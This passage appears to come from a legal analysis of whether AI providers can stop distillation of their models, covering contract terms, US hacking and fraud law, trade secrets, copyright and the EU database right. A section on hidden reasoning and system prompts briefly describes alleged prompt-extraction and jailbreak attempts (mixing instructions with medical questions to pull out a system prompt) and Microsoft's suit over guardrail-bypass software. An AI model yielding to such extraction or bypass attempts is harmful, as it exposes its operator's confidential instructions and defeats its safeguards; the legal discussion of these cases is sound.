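The provider's loss is often the weakest part of the claim. A distiller who uses the API pays for every answer, so the provider may have made a profit on the campaign. The main harm comes later, when customers switch to the student model. But Anthropic's commercial terms exclude liability for lost profits and limit each party's liability, including a distiller's, to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

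Damages under these terms could therefore at most double what a distiller paid for the answers. Someone who collected a thousand examples would owe a few hundred dollars at most. California law governs most customers' contracts with Anthropic and restricts how far people can limit liability for their own fraud, so a distiller who lied to get access might lose this protection. OpenAI's terms for individuals limit only OpenAI's liability, which leaves it more room to claim damages.

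Providers can also suspend the account immediately, and both companies' terms let them ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, without going through arbitration first. *Position* (2026), a paper on liability for training data, describes a case in which a court enforced a licence on data that copyright did not protect and sent the case back for a permanent injunction. An injunction is most valuable before the developer releases the student model, because no court can recall every copy of the weights once they are published.

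A company in Hangzhou with no assets in the United States can ignore an injunction from a California court. An arbitration award is easier to enforce abroad, because China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts recognise such awards. Anthropic's terms send claims for damages to arbitration, so it could take an award to a Chinese court. That court could still refuse to enforce it on public policy grounds, and the award might be too small to justify the effort.

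### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

A defendant in the United States would probably argue that federal copyright law overrides the no-training clause. Contract law is state law, and the Copyright Act pre-empts, or displaces, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Pre-emption can apply even to material that has no copyright, which probably includes most of a model's answers. Otherwise a company could use its terms to claim control that Congress chose not to give it.

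American courts disagree about when copyright law overrides contract terms that restrict copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a licence that barred commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright applies to everyone. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a similar claim. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was in substance a copyright claim.

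Henderson and Lemley consider the Genius case "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation, but one difference might help a provider. Google showed the transcriptions to its own users, while a distiller trains on the answers and may never publish them.

The most worrying decision for providers is *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), from a federal trial court in California. Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X, formerly Twitter. Judge Alsup held that X could not use its terms to control posts it did not own, partly because this would prevent people from relying on fair use, which allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. He distinguished X's standard terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also use standard terms, and both give away their rights in the output. But a trial judge's decision does not bind other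 courts. Henderson and Lemley say only that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, "perhaps" rejects the approach in *ProCD*.

Rules against false identities and resale are safer because they concern access rather than copying. The provider must still show a loss caused by the access itself. According to Variant, X failed to do so because it claimed only losses from the copying and sale of data.

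When Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping, Anthropic took the opposite position, arguing that Reddit's contract claims belonged under federal copyright law. In March 2026 a federal court disagreed and sent the case back to state court. Anthropic would want the same ruling on its own contract claims if it sued a distiller.

Under the Court of Justice's decision in *Ryanair v PR Aviation*, a website owner in the EU can use a contract to restrict how others use a database that no statutory right protects.

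### Forbidden access and forbidden purposes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or who exceed the access they have, and it allows criminal charges and private lawsuits. For years, many courts held that people exceeded their access whenever they used a computer in a way its owner had forbidden, so breaking a website's terms could count as hacking.

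The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his access covered that record and his reason for looking it up did not matter. To break this part of the law, he would have had to enter an area of the system that was closed to him. The Court worried that a broader reading would criminalise ordinary breaches of website terms, such as using a pseudonym on Facebook.

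Much like the sergeant, a paying customer who requests solutions to algebra problems and trains a rival model on them was allowed to receive the solutions but not to use them for that purpose. Breaking the no-training clause is therefore generally not enough for a CFAA claim. Getting a model to reveal something it was trained to withhold probably isn't enough either. Henderson and Lemley think it is a stretch to call clever prompting "hacking", which suggests that DeepSeek's attempts to obtain reasoning traces would not count as hacking.

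The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can close off a system, or whether written rules can too. A court might treat Anthropic's ban on companies with majority Chinese ownership differently from its no-training clause, because the ban restricts who may access the system rather than why they use it.

### Returning after a ban

A provider has a much better claim against someone whose access it has already revoked. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. Variant writes that courts have accepted the same theory against people who use fake accounts to return to a service that requires a login.

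Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. The comparison with distillation is imperfect because a distiller with a false account gets answers that any customer could buy, not protected records, so the case against the distiller would have to rest on the ban.

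The provider therefore has to show that the distiller knew about the ban. If the provider closes an account registered to an invented consultant, it hasn't clearly told Moonshot to stay away. The provider would have a stronger case if it wrote directly to Moonshot to withdraw permission for the company and anyone acting for it, and kept evidence linking later accounts to Moonshot.

In a private lawsuit, the provider must also show a loss of at least $5,000. Some courts count only harm to the computer system, while others include the cost of investigating the intrusion and improving security. The time two engineers spend investigating a campaign could easily cost $5,000. Under the stricter approach, the provider might have no loss to claim, because the distiller's queries did not damage anything. An older claim, trespass to chattels, has the same weakness, since it usually requires damage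 to the servers or a loss of capacity.

### Fraud and European offences

Using a false identity to get access might also be fraud. The US wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money or property by lying over electronic communications. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant meant to cause the victim a financial loss. That ruling would help prosecutors against a distiller who paid full price under a false name. But they would still have to persuade a court that the model's answers were the provider's property, which is difficult when the provider's terms give ownership of the answers to the customer. The case would be simpler if the distiller had invented a start-up to get free credits.

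The nearest British offence is in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it a crime to seek access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. A banned customer who returns fits this description better than a current customer who breaks the no-training clause. EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access when the offender gets past a security measure. Its preamble says that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution, a result similar to that in *Van Buren*.

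### Applying the law to three distillers

Suppose a software company in Texas opens an Anthropic account in its own name, spends $40,000 on programming answers in a year and trains a rival model on them. Anthropic knows who accepted the terms and can ask for the company's training records. Anthropic has a contract claim, but probably no CFAA claim. Its damages can't exceed $40,000 unless it gets around the liability limit, and the company will argue that the no-training clause is invalid. An injunction against releasing the model would be worth far more to Anthropic than damages.

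Now suppose Anthropic bans the company, and the company returns through an account in an employee's name. It has given false information to get access, so Anthropic has a good argument under the CFAA. If the company were in Beijing, Anthropic would have much the same legal claims but little chance of enforcing them. Just Security says unauthorised-access charges may fit distillation campaigns better than trade secret charges, but it prefers sanctions because it expects indictments of people in China to be hard to enforce.

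A third company never opens an account and instead buys 50,000 Claude answers from the maker of a browser extension, whose users agreed to share their chats. The buyer has made no promise to Anthropic and has not used its computers, so Anthropic probably has no contract or CFAA claim against it. If the buyer had commissioned those particular answers, Anthropic could argue that the buyer helped someone break the terms. That argument would be much harder to make about a dataset that already existed.

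Anthropic might have a claim against the seller, because its commercial terms forbid customers from supporting someone else's attempt to train a competing model. But it would have to show that those terms applied to the seller and that the seller supported such an attempt. Henderson and Lemley note that AI companies generally don't stop customers from sharing output. Purchased datasets are therefore a serious gap in contract protection, especially since resellers already sell their customers' logs.

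### Whether a provider may forbid competition

Critics argue that no-training clauses restrict competition. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it sells to customers on condition that they don't compete. Henderson and Lemley cite *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), where a court let a case proceed on the allegation that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that had agreed not to compete with it. They also object that AI companies train on other people's work, defend this as fair use, and then try to stop competitors from learning from their models in the same way.

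Providers answer that they paid for the research and computers, and shouldn't have to help a competitor build a substitute. They add that other software companies have similar terms. A rival can still hire experts to write training data or use an open-weight model whose licence allows distillation. Variant wants distillation to remain available, but acknowledges that a challenger would have to show actual harm to competition, which may be hard when the provider is one of many laboratories. That defence is weaker if all the leading providers impose the same restriction, because a developer can't avoid it by switching between them.

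OpenAI's terms ban using its output to develop competing models. Anthropic's ban covers any "competing product or service", so a start-up that used Claude to write code for a rival programming assistant could break it without training a model. This broader ban is harder to defend than OpenAI's as protection against distillation, and looks more like an ordinary agreement not to compete.

In *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, Jenkins (2026) says it is debatable whether EU law would treat Anthropic's restrictions on consumers as unfair. She is more concerned about limits on using Claude through other companies' tools, and thinks these limits deserve closer scrutiny if Anthropic has significant market power.

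### Why providers have not sued

According to Henderson and Lemley, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its AI terms by early 2025. As of early December 2026, no leading provider appears to have sued a company for distilling its model, despite public accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba.

In the closest case, which did not concern distillation, Microsoft (2025) sued a group over software designed to get around the safety guardrails of AI services. It brought claims under the CFAA and several other laws, including tortious interference, and sought damages and an injunction. The case shows that a provider is willing to use these laws against people who misuse its models, but the court did not have to decide whether a customer may train on a model's answers.

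The best-known alleged distillers are in China, where an American judgment would be hard to enforce. A distiller in the United States would be easier to sue, but Henderson and Lemley warn that the AI companies would be unsympathetic plaintiffs because they scrape other people's websites. If a provider won, website owners could use the decision against it. If it lost, customers would know that the no-training clause was unenforceable. Until a court rules on the clause, it may still deter companies with cautious lawyers. Newman and Sawicki cite research showing that legally void contract terms can still discourage people.

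## Claiming trade secrets or copyright in a model's answers

Unlike a contract, trade secret law can apply to someone who gets information second-hand, if that person knew or had reason to know that the source had obtained it improperly. A provider could therefore use trade secret law against a distiller who hides its involvement by using a reseller. But the provider would first have to show that its model contains a secret, even though it sells the model's answers to millions of people, and that the distiller took that secret.

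### What the provider has to show

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main US statute, protects information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The provider must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly. The EU Trade Secrets Directive sets similar conditions.

A single answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, isn't secret, because anyone with an account can get it and post it online. Jenkins thinks it is a stretch to call outputs confidential when thousands of users can get them. The weights are secret, but a distiller never receives them. The provider therefore has to identify information that stays secret from customers who read the answers but is revealed to someone who collects enough of them.

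A trade secret's value has to come from its secrecy. A customer pays for a corrected program because it works, and it would work just as well if everyone had it. What the model has learned is a better candidate for trade secret protection, because much of its value to the provider depends on competitors not having it.

Providers protect the model and slow bulk collection with measures such as keeping the weights on their own servers and banning suspicious accounts. These measures don't make the answers confidential, because customers are generally free to share them.

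The Act's list of improper means includes misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and electronic espionage. Opening thousands of accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation, so this condition is the easiest to meet against a disguised campaign, but it is much harder to meet against a company that pays under its own name. Fraud alone isn't enough, because someone who lies to get information that isn't secret has not taken a trade secret.

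### A secret sold one answer at a time

*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) sets out the best argument for the provider. On this theory, the secret is "the aggregate of learned representations", meaning everything that training has built into the model. The provider spent billions of dollars creating it and has never released it. Customers see only the model's individual answers, and no ordinary customer sees enough of them to reproduce what the model learned, but a distiller who collects millions of well-chosen answers does.

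This argument has some support, because a student trained on 3,000 solved problems can also solve other problems, so it has apparently learned something more general than the text it was given. When the student was already capable, as with s1, it is hard to say how much of that came from the teacher.

American law protects some compilations of public information as trade secrets. A customer list, for example, can be a trade secret even if every name on it is in the telephone book. The case closest to distillation concerns such a compilation.

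### Compulife v. Newman

Compulife maintains a database of life insurance premiums. Most of the rates are public, but some are not, and only the company's founder knows the method for combining them. Compulife sells licences to insurance agents. The public can get free quotes on its website, Term4Sale, by entering details such as age, sex and smoking status.

In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman*, Judge Newsom (2020) recounted that a group of competitors obtained Compulife's data in two ways. One of them emailed Compulife and gave the impression that he worked for licensed customers. The company sent him code that connected his websites to a copy of the database, and the websites drew quotes from it for several years. The group also hired a hacker, whose bot requested quotes from Term4Sale for every possible combination of personal details in two postal districts, one in New York and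 one in Florida. In four days it collected more than 43 million quotes, which would have taken people thousands of hours.

The first trial judge ruled for the competitors on the claim about the bot, reasoning that nobody can steal quotes that are free to the public. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, rejected that reasoning. Newsom wrote that taking enough quotes "must amount to misappropriation of the underlying secret at some point", because otherwise the law's protection for compilations would be meaningless. Misappropriation required taking only a substantial portion of the database, not all of it.

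Newsom also wrote that collecting data from a website can be improper even if the website is public. Compulife had invited people to look up as many quotes as a person could, but a bot can collect far more. He compared the bot to photographers in an earlier case who flew over a DuPont chemical plant. They broke no aviation rule, but the court in that case still held that they had used improper means to learn DuPont's process. The Eleventh Circuit did not decide whether the bot had taken enough quotes or whether its use was improper, and sent both questions back to the trial court.

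Compulife won the second trial on its trade secret claims. The court issued an injunction, awarded $184,225.87 in damages and twice that amount in punitive damages, and held all four defendants liable for the full sum. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the result in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Moses Newman* (Brasher, 2024). Nobody knew what share of the database the competitors had taken, and estimates of the number of quotes ranged from 3 million to 43.5 million. But the court inferred from Compulife's falling revenue and subscriptions that the competitors had taken enough to threaten its business.

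Term4Sale had no user agreement at the time, according to the law firm Proskauer's *court rules that scraping of public data by competitor constitutes trade secret* (2024), so Compulife won its claim over the bot without showing that anyone had broken the website's terms. In *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, McCarthy (2020) criticised the first appeal decision for expanding liability while other appeals courts were narrowing it under the federal hacking law.

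### How answers differ from insurance quotes

Tishler can easily imagine a court applying *Compulife* to distillation. Sokhansanj regards the case as the outer limit of trade secret law and doubts that it reaches that far. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, from the legal newsletter Legal Layer, favours providers but admits that this use of the case is untested.

The biggest difference is what the defendant ends up with. Enough scraped quotes make a partial copy of Compulife's database, and the competitors' websites could give customers the same figures. Claude generates each answer when a customer asks, rather than looking it up in a table, and 28.8 million answers together contain none of its weights. A student trained on them has different weights. If the secret is the teacher's weights, the distiller has acquired no part of them. The claim could instead treat skill at mathematics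 as the secret, but Legal Layer concedes that no court protects a competitor's general ability to be good at something.

It is also unclear what a "substantial portion" of a model would be. The bot in Compulife could work through every combination of age, sex and smoking status in a district, but there is no complete list of prompts for a model. A provider could follow Compulife and rely on lost sales. But a student model may win customers because it is cheaper or started from a good base model, so lost sales are a poor measure of how much the distiller took. Someone who collected only a thousand answers would be hard to hold liable under any measure. The EU database right, unlike American trade secret law, has an explicit rule on repeated small takings.

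Newsom's contrast between people and bots is also less useful to an AI provider, because an API exists so that software can send requests, and a bank may lawfully send a million in a day. The false accounts are more like the misleading email to Compulife, which Newsom thought could plausibly count as misrepresentation. Brasher added that scraping can be perfectly legitimate, and stressed that these defendants had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their bot work. Distillers don't need to copy code, because providers publish instructions for using their APIs.

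If a court did accept the theory, liability could spread widely. Tishler describes a start-up that builds its product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled it from a leading one. The start-up would be at risk if it knew or had reason to know about the distillation. Because the US agencies have publicly accused Moonshot and Alibaba, American companies that build on Kimi or Qwen might find it harder to claim they didn't know. They could answer that anyone can download the weights, so whatever the weights contain is no longer secret.

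### The right to reverse engineer

Compulife's competitors never argued that they had reverse engineered anything, so Newsom left the question open. A distiller would certainly argue it. Reverse engineering means working out from a product how it was made or how it works, as when a food company buys a rival's sauce and tries to reconstruct the recipe. The Supreme Court treated reverse engineering as a fair way to learn a secret in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), and the Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly excludes it from its definition of improper means.

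A distiller buys a model's answers and uses them to work out how to produce similar ones. Tishler sees a possible difference in the provider's choice to keep the model and sell only its answers, but the sauce maker also keeps the recipe and sells only the sauce. *AI distillation and the law*, from Monash Lens, finds that distillation has the structure of reverse engineering, because the distiller treats the model as a black box and studies its behaviour.

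Under Recital 16 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is lawful unless the parties have agreed otherwise by contract. Jenkins sees no obvious reason to treat prompting a public AI service differently. However, Anthropic's consumer terms ban both reverse engineering and training competing models, so a provider with such terms has a better argument in Europe against a customer who accepted them than against someone who bought the answers from a third party.

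The American statute has no such exception in its text, and Tishler calls the effect of a provider's terms an open question. Legal Layer argues that knowingly breaking a no-training clause removes the protection for reverse engineering. It relies on *ProCD* and *Bowers v. Baystate*, in which a court enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering. Those decisions show that a customer who breaks such a promise can be liable for breach of contract, but not that the customer has also stolen a secret. The statute's list refers to a duty to maintain secrecy, and a customer who may post every answer online has no such duty.

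A distiller that used fake accounts has a weaker defense because it did not acquire the answers lawfully. The provider's best case is therefore against a large campaign run under false names, but the provider would still have to persuade the court that the answers revealed a secret. Under current law it would probably fail, which helps explain proposals to extend trade secret law to distillation.

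### Hidden reasoning and system prompts

A provider has a better claim to material that it does not sell. If a distiller obtains full reasoning traces that the provider hides, each trace is secret on its own, so the provider no longer has to argue that millions of public answers add up to a secret. Sokhansanj agrees that the case would be different if distillers could obtain complete hidden traces or the probabilities of individual tokens, but sees no evidence that they have.

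The reasoning that DeepSeek had Claude reconstruct may be excellent training material, but Claude generated it in response to DeepSeek's prompts, so it isn't the trace that Anthropic had hidden. To prove that a distiller obtained the hidden trace, a provider would have to compare that trace with the text its model returned. A distiller would reply that information the model reveals when prompted was never well protected.

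A system prompt looks more like a traditional trade secret than a model's answers do. It is a set of instructions, usually written by the provider's staff, that the model receives before the customer's message. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for medical questions, sued three competitors in 2025 over alleged attempts to extract such information. In its complaint against Pathway Medical, it accused a Pathway co-founder of trying to obtain its "full prompt with exemplars" by mixing instructions to the model with medical questions. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret.

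None of the three suits produced a ruling on whether such a claim is sound. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the first suit, against Pathway, after Doximity, another defendant, bought the company. A week later OpenEvidence settled with Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence and Doximity settled their dispute in October 2026. In July 2026, Sokhansanj mentioned a trade secret suit over jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) that settled before the court reached the merits. This is probably the Veracity case, the only one of the three that had settled by then.

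Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) points to the main question the suits left open, which is whether competitors can "readily ascertain" information by prompting a model for it. If they can do so by proper means, the information isn't a trade secret. Even a victory for OpenEvidence would have protected only its instructions, and a student model can learn to solve equations from a teacher model's answers without seeing the teacher's system prompt.

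### Copyright and patents

Copyright would apply even to people who never accepted the provider's terms, but it protects only works by human authors, and a US court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine cannot be an author. Customers sometimes contribute enough of their own writing for the result to be protected, but then they own the copyright. If the provider did have any rights in an answer, its terms would usually have transferred them to the customer, so the customer would not infringe by using it. Henderson and Lemley also think model creators are unlikely to own copyright in the outputs.

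The cost of building a model doesn't support a copyright claim in its answers. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the work of compiling a telephone directory did not entitle it to copyright protection. Copyright doesn't cover methods of operation either, so a provider cannot claim copyright in a way of solving problems. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2025), competitors had copied 84% of the code for Compulife's online form. Brasher agreed that most of the features Compulife relied on, such as the obvious name "BirthYear", were unprotected, and the Southern District of Florida found that the arrangement of the code was not protected either.

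A distiller's training set contains the teacher's answers word for word, although most finished students fit Monash Lens's description of distillation as copying behaviour and not text. If the provider owned a copyright in the answers, the distiller would have to defend those copies as fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a federal court rejected that defence from Ross, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Ross appealed. Distillers are therefore safe from copyright claims mainly because the answers have no human author and the provider has given up its rights in them, and less because of how a student learns.

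Patents protect the way an invention works, so they suit AI technology better, but distillation rarely copies the invention. A provider would have to show that the student's design or training falls within the claims of its patent, and similar answers don't prove that. The s1 team trained a Qwen model on Gemini's answers without learning how Google had built Gemini. Jenkins notes that Google and other companies, but not Anthropic, own patents related to distillation itself. Applying for a patent also means publishing how the invention works, so a provider cannot both patent a training method and keep it secret. According to Sokhansanj, the leading laboratories have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

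### The charge of double standards

The companies that object to distillation built their own models from other people's writing. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. In 2025 Anthropic and Meta each persuaded a federal judge that training a language model on books was fair use. Anthropic complains that others are using its costly work to make a cheap competitor, and Jenkins finds this hard to take seriously because authors and artists have long said the same about AI companies. Authors arguably have the better legal case, since copyright protects their books but not most of Claude's answers.

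The usual reply is that a company may learn from a book it bought or a web page anyone can open, while the distillers used false identities to get around bans. Sokhansanj accepts this distinction and wants policy to concentrate on fraudulent access. The distinction is sound, but a similar one has counted against Anthropic. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup, who also decided X's case against Bright Data, held that training on books was fair use but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic had downloaded millions of them and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

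The reply also doesn't work against a customer who pays under its own name and breaks only the no-training clause. Reddit accuses Anthropic of roughly the same conduct, taking text from a service whose terms forbid it and training a model on it. To object, a provider has to argue that learning from text can be wrong even when the learner did not lie to get it, and the authors suing AI companies could quote that argument in court.

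## Applying the EU database right to cumulative extraction

In *Compulife*, American judges had to decide, without guidance from the statute, when taking many free quotes amounted to stealing the database. The EU has had a written rule on this since 1996. Directive 96/9/EC, the Database Directive, gives the maker of a database a right over its contents that expressly covers repeated small takings. No other existing law comes as close to banning them, but the directive probably doesn't apply to an ordinary language model.

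### What the Directive protects

The Directive defines a database as a collection of independent items, arranged systematically or methodically, that people can access individually. Copyright rarely protects such a collection, because a useful database is as complete as possible and in an obvious order, such as alphabetical, which leaves its maker few creative choices. The Directive therefore created a separate database right that protects investment. This right applies whether or not copyright covers the items themselves, so it would not matter that most of a model's answers have no copyright because they lack a human author.

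Under Article 7(1), a database maker who shows a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents can stop others from extracting or re-utilising the whole or a substantial part. Extracting means transferring the contents to another medium, and re-utilising means making them available to the public. A part can be substantial because of its size or because of how much of the investment went into it.

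Article 7(5) forbids the "repeated and systematic" extraction or re-utilisation of insubstantial parts if this conflicts with a normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably prejudices the maker's legitimate interests.

Under Article 8, the maker of a publicly available database can't prevent lawful users, such as customers, from taking insubstantial parts "for any purposes whatsoever", and Article 15 voids any contrary contract term. But lawful users may not do anything that conflicts with normal exploitation of the database.

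Protection lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment in the contents can start a new term. Article 11 limits the right to EU nationals and residents, and to companies formed under the law of an EU country and based in the EU. The UK kept its own version for British makers after leaving the EU.

### When small takings add up

The leading case is *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*. The board ran British racing and kept a database covering more than a million horses. The Court of Appeal's *BHB v William Hill* (2005) puts the cost of running the database at about £4 million a year, with about 80 staff. William Hill, a bookmaker, listed each day's runners on its betting website, using names from newspapers and from a subscription service that drew on the board's database. SCL's *ECJ Delivers Blow to Database Owners* reports the board's argument that these tiny daily extractions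 added up to an infringement.

The European Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Neither the obtaining, verification nor presentation of the contents* (2004), explains why the board lost. Article 7(5) covers takings whose cumulative effect is to reconstitute the whole or a substantial part of the database, or make it available to the public, and so seriously harm the maker's investment. William Hill took data repeatedly and systematically, before every race, but there was no possibility that its lists would add up to a substantial part of the database.

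The Court also refused to count the cost of creating data, because "obtaining" means seeking out and collecting existing materials. The board fixed the time and place of each race and decided which horses could run, so its spending on those tasks went into creating the lists. Checking an owner's identity before accepting a horse was also part of creating them. Since the board had made no separate investment in the names William Hill took, they weren't a qualitatively substantial part of the database either.

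When the case returned to England, the board's barrister argued that the board had only gathered existing facts, because owners phoned in to say which horses they wanted to run. Lord Justice Jacob rejected this because only the board could issue the official list, and its approval turned the owners' wishes into new information.

Two rulings of Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2010 make the cumulative test more precise. One of them, *Zweite Zahnarztmeinung II* ("second dental opinion"), concerned a database that users filled in through an online form. According to the headnotes published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the court held that 10% of the data was not a substantial part by volume. But it also held that repeated takings infringe the right before they add up to a substantial part, if they are aimed at such a part and would reach it by continuing.

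In *Autobahnmaut* (2010), a fuel-card company gave each customer early online access to that customer's own lorry toll records. The court did not decide whether one customer's records were a substantial part of the toll operator's database, because the company supplied records to all its customers and together these were substantial. The court also distinguished between obtained and created data within a single record. The operator had obtained the date and length of each journey, which exist whether or not anyone records them, but had created the toll it calculated from them.

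The fuel-card company distributed data to many users, whereas a distiller collects data through many accounts. Still, the court's reasoning suggests that splitting a collection among accounts shouldn't help someone who controls them all. The maker would have to prove that control, with the same kinds of evidence used to link accounts in a distillation campaign.

A company that bought a reseller's logs could be liable under the database right even if it never agreed to the provider's terms. According to a summary of the British case *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*, extraction does not require direct access to the database, and a maker who publishes the contents keeps the right.

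### Harm to the investment

*Innoweb v Wegener* (2013) concerned GasPedaal, a Dutch website that passed each visitor's used-car search to several other sites in real time. One was AutoTrack, which had between 190,000 and 200,000 adverts, according to Osborne Clarke's *Dutch database dust up* (2014). Each visitor saw only the adverts that matched a search, but the Court held that GasPedaal re-utilised the whole or a substantial part of AutoTrack's database, because it let anyone search all of it without visiting AutoTrack. Mondaq's *EU court rules that meta search engine infringes database right* notes that AutoTrack stood to lose advertising income, and that the Court compared GasPedaal to a "parasitical competing product" that resembled the database without containing its data.

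A student model resembles GasPedaal less than a provider might hope. Both compete with the original without containing a copy, but GasPedaal delivered AutoTrack's own adverts and needed AutoTrack for every search, whereas a finished student model answers without contacting its teacher. A reseller that passes each customer's question to Claude is much more like GasPedaal, though Claude would still have to qualify as a database for the right to apply.

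In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) made harm to the database maker's investment an explicit condition of infringement. Melons ran a search engine that copied and indexed job adverts from several websites, including CV-Online's, and sent users to the original pages. The Court found that this was extraction and re-utilisation, but held that CV-Online could prohibit it only if Melons's activity put the recovery of CV-Online's investment at risk. National courts must balance the maker's interest in recovering its investment against the interest of users and competitors in accessing the information and building new products with it.

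Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Access to information and competition concerns enter the sui generis rights infringement* (2021) predicts that this test will favour innovative products that greatly benefit consumers and do little harm to the investment, but that courts will not excuse a product that seriously threatens the investment, even if it benefits consumers. A cheap student model that draws customers away from its teacher would probably count as a serious threat.

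### A million records and 500 accounts

Imagine a company in Dublin that has spent heavily on collecting and checking a million records about industrial chemicals. It sells access and lets each account see 20 records a day. A competitor opens 500 accounts under different names. If $K$ accounts each view $r$ records a day for $D$ days, and none of them views a record another has already seen, together they take a share

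$$\frac{K\,r\,D}{M}$$

of a database with $M$ records. The competitor's accounts take 10,000 records a day, or 1% of the database. If they pick records at random, some will be repeats, and the expected share is about

$$1-e^{-KrD/M}$$

After 45 days the competitor would have 45% of the database with good coordination and 36% without it.

| Who takes the records | Records taken | Share of the database | Likely result |
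|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, 45 days | 900 | 0.09% | Lawful, and the contract can't forbid it |
| The competitor, stopped after 10 days | 100,000 | 10% | Infringes if the competitor was aiming for a substantial part |
| The competitor, 45 days | 450,000 | 45% | Probably a substantial part already |
| 500 unrelated customers, 45 days | 450,000 | 45% | Lawful, because nobody holds more than 900 |
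| A news site that shows the 50 latest records each day, one year | 18,250 | 1.8% | Probably lawful, like William Hill's lists |

No court has set a percentage at which a part becomes substantial, so the third row is a matter of judgement. The second row depends on evidence of what the competitor intended, such as software that works through the records in order and skips those it already has.

A much smaller part of the database could also be substantial in quality. If the Dublin company had spent half its budget on laboratory tests to check 5,000 of the records, those records would make up 0.5% of the contents but represent half the investment. A high market price alone would not make them substantial, because the right protects the investment, not the value of the information.

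### Whether weights or answers form a database

To apply the same test to a model, a provider first has to identify the database, which could be the model's weights or its answers.

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) argues that a file of model weights could count as a database. The file is a collection of numbers that software can retrieve individually. The numbers mean nothing to a human reader, but in *Verlag Esterbauer* the Court of Justice accepted that a topographic map could be a database and said that an item's value depends on whoever is interested in it, even if that person is not a typical user. Many people are interested in weights. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, lists whether weights are protected databases among the key open questions about AI models.

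Model weights are hard to classify as a database because a database's contents must be "independent", which the Court takes to mean that they can be separated without affecting their informative value. A point taken from a map still shows where a bridge is. A single weight of 0.0137 is uninformative on its own because its effect in the model depends on millions of others. The file is valuable because all the weights can be run together.

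Answers are better candidates in this respect, because a solution to one algebra problem is useful without the solution to another. But the provider has no stored answer to look up before a customer asks. The provider may keep a searchable log of past conversations, which could well be a database, but a distiller who sends new prompts takes nothing from that log. If the provider saved popular answers and served them again, the saved answers might qualify as a small collection.

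Article 43 of the Data Act, an EU regulation that has applied since September 2025, removes the database right from data that connected products and their related services obtain or generate, such as readings from a car or a smart thermostat. An ordinary chatbot isn't a connected product, so this doesn't settle the matter. But the article could be another obstacle for the provider of a model built into a car or a household robot.

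### Whether training obtains or creates

A provider can easily prove a large investment, but most of it went into producing weights and answers that did not exist before. After *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, that spending does not seem to count toward the substantial investment that the database right requires.

The Wolters Kluwer post concedes that this condition is hard to satisfy but offers three arguments that it might be met. The first is that weights represent information already in the training data, so training might be a way of collecting it. The second is that weights are numbers, which already exist. Finally, the post quotes the law professor Matthias Leistner, who suggests that the costly structuring of raw data might be an investment in presenting the contents.

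The racing board's barrister made much the same argument as the first of these, and it failed. Owners' wishes existed before the official list, as web pages exist before the weights, but the board turned those wishes into something only it could supply, and the developer does the same with web pages. The point about numbers would also imply that football leagues do not create their fixture lists, since every date in them was already in the calendar, yet the Court held that the leagues had created them.

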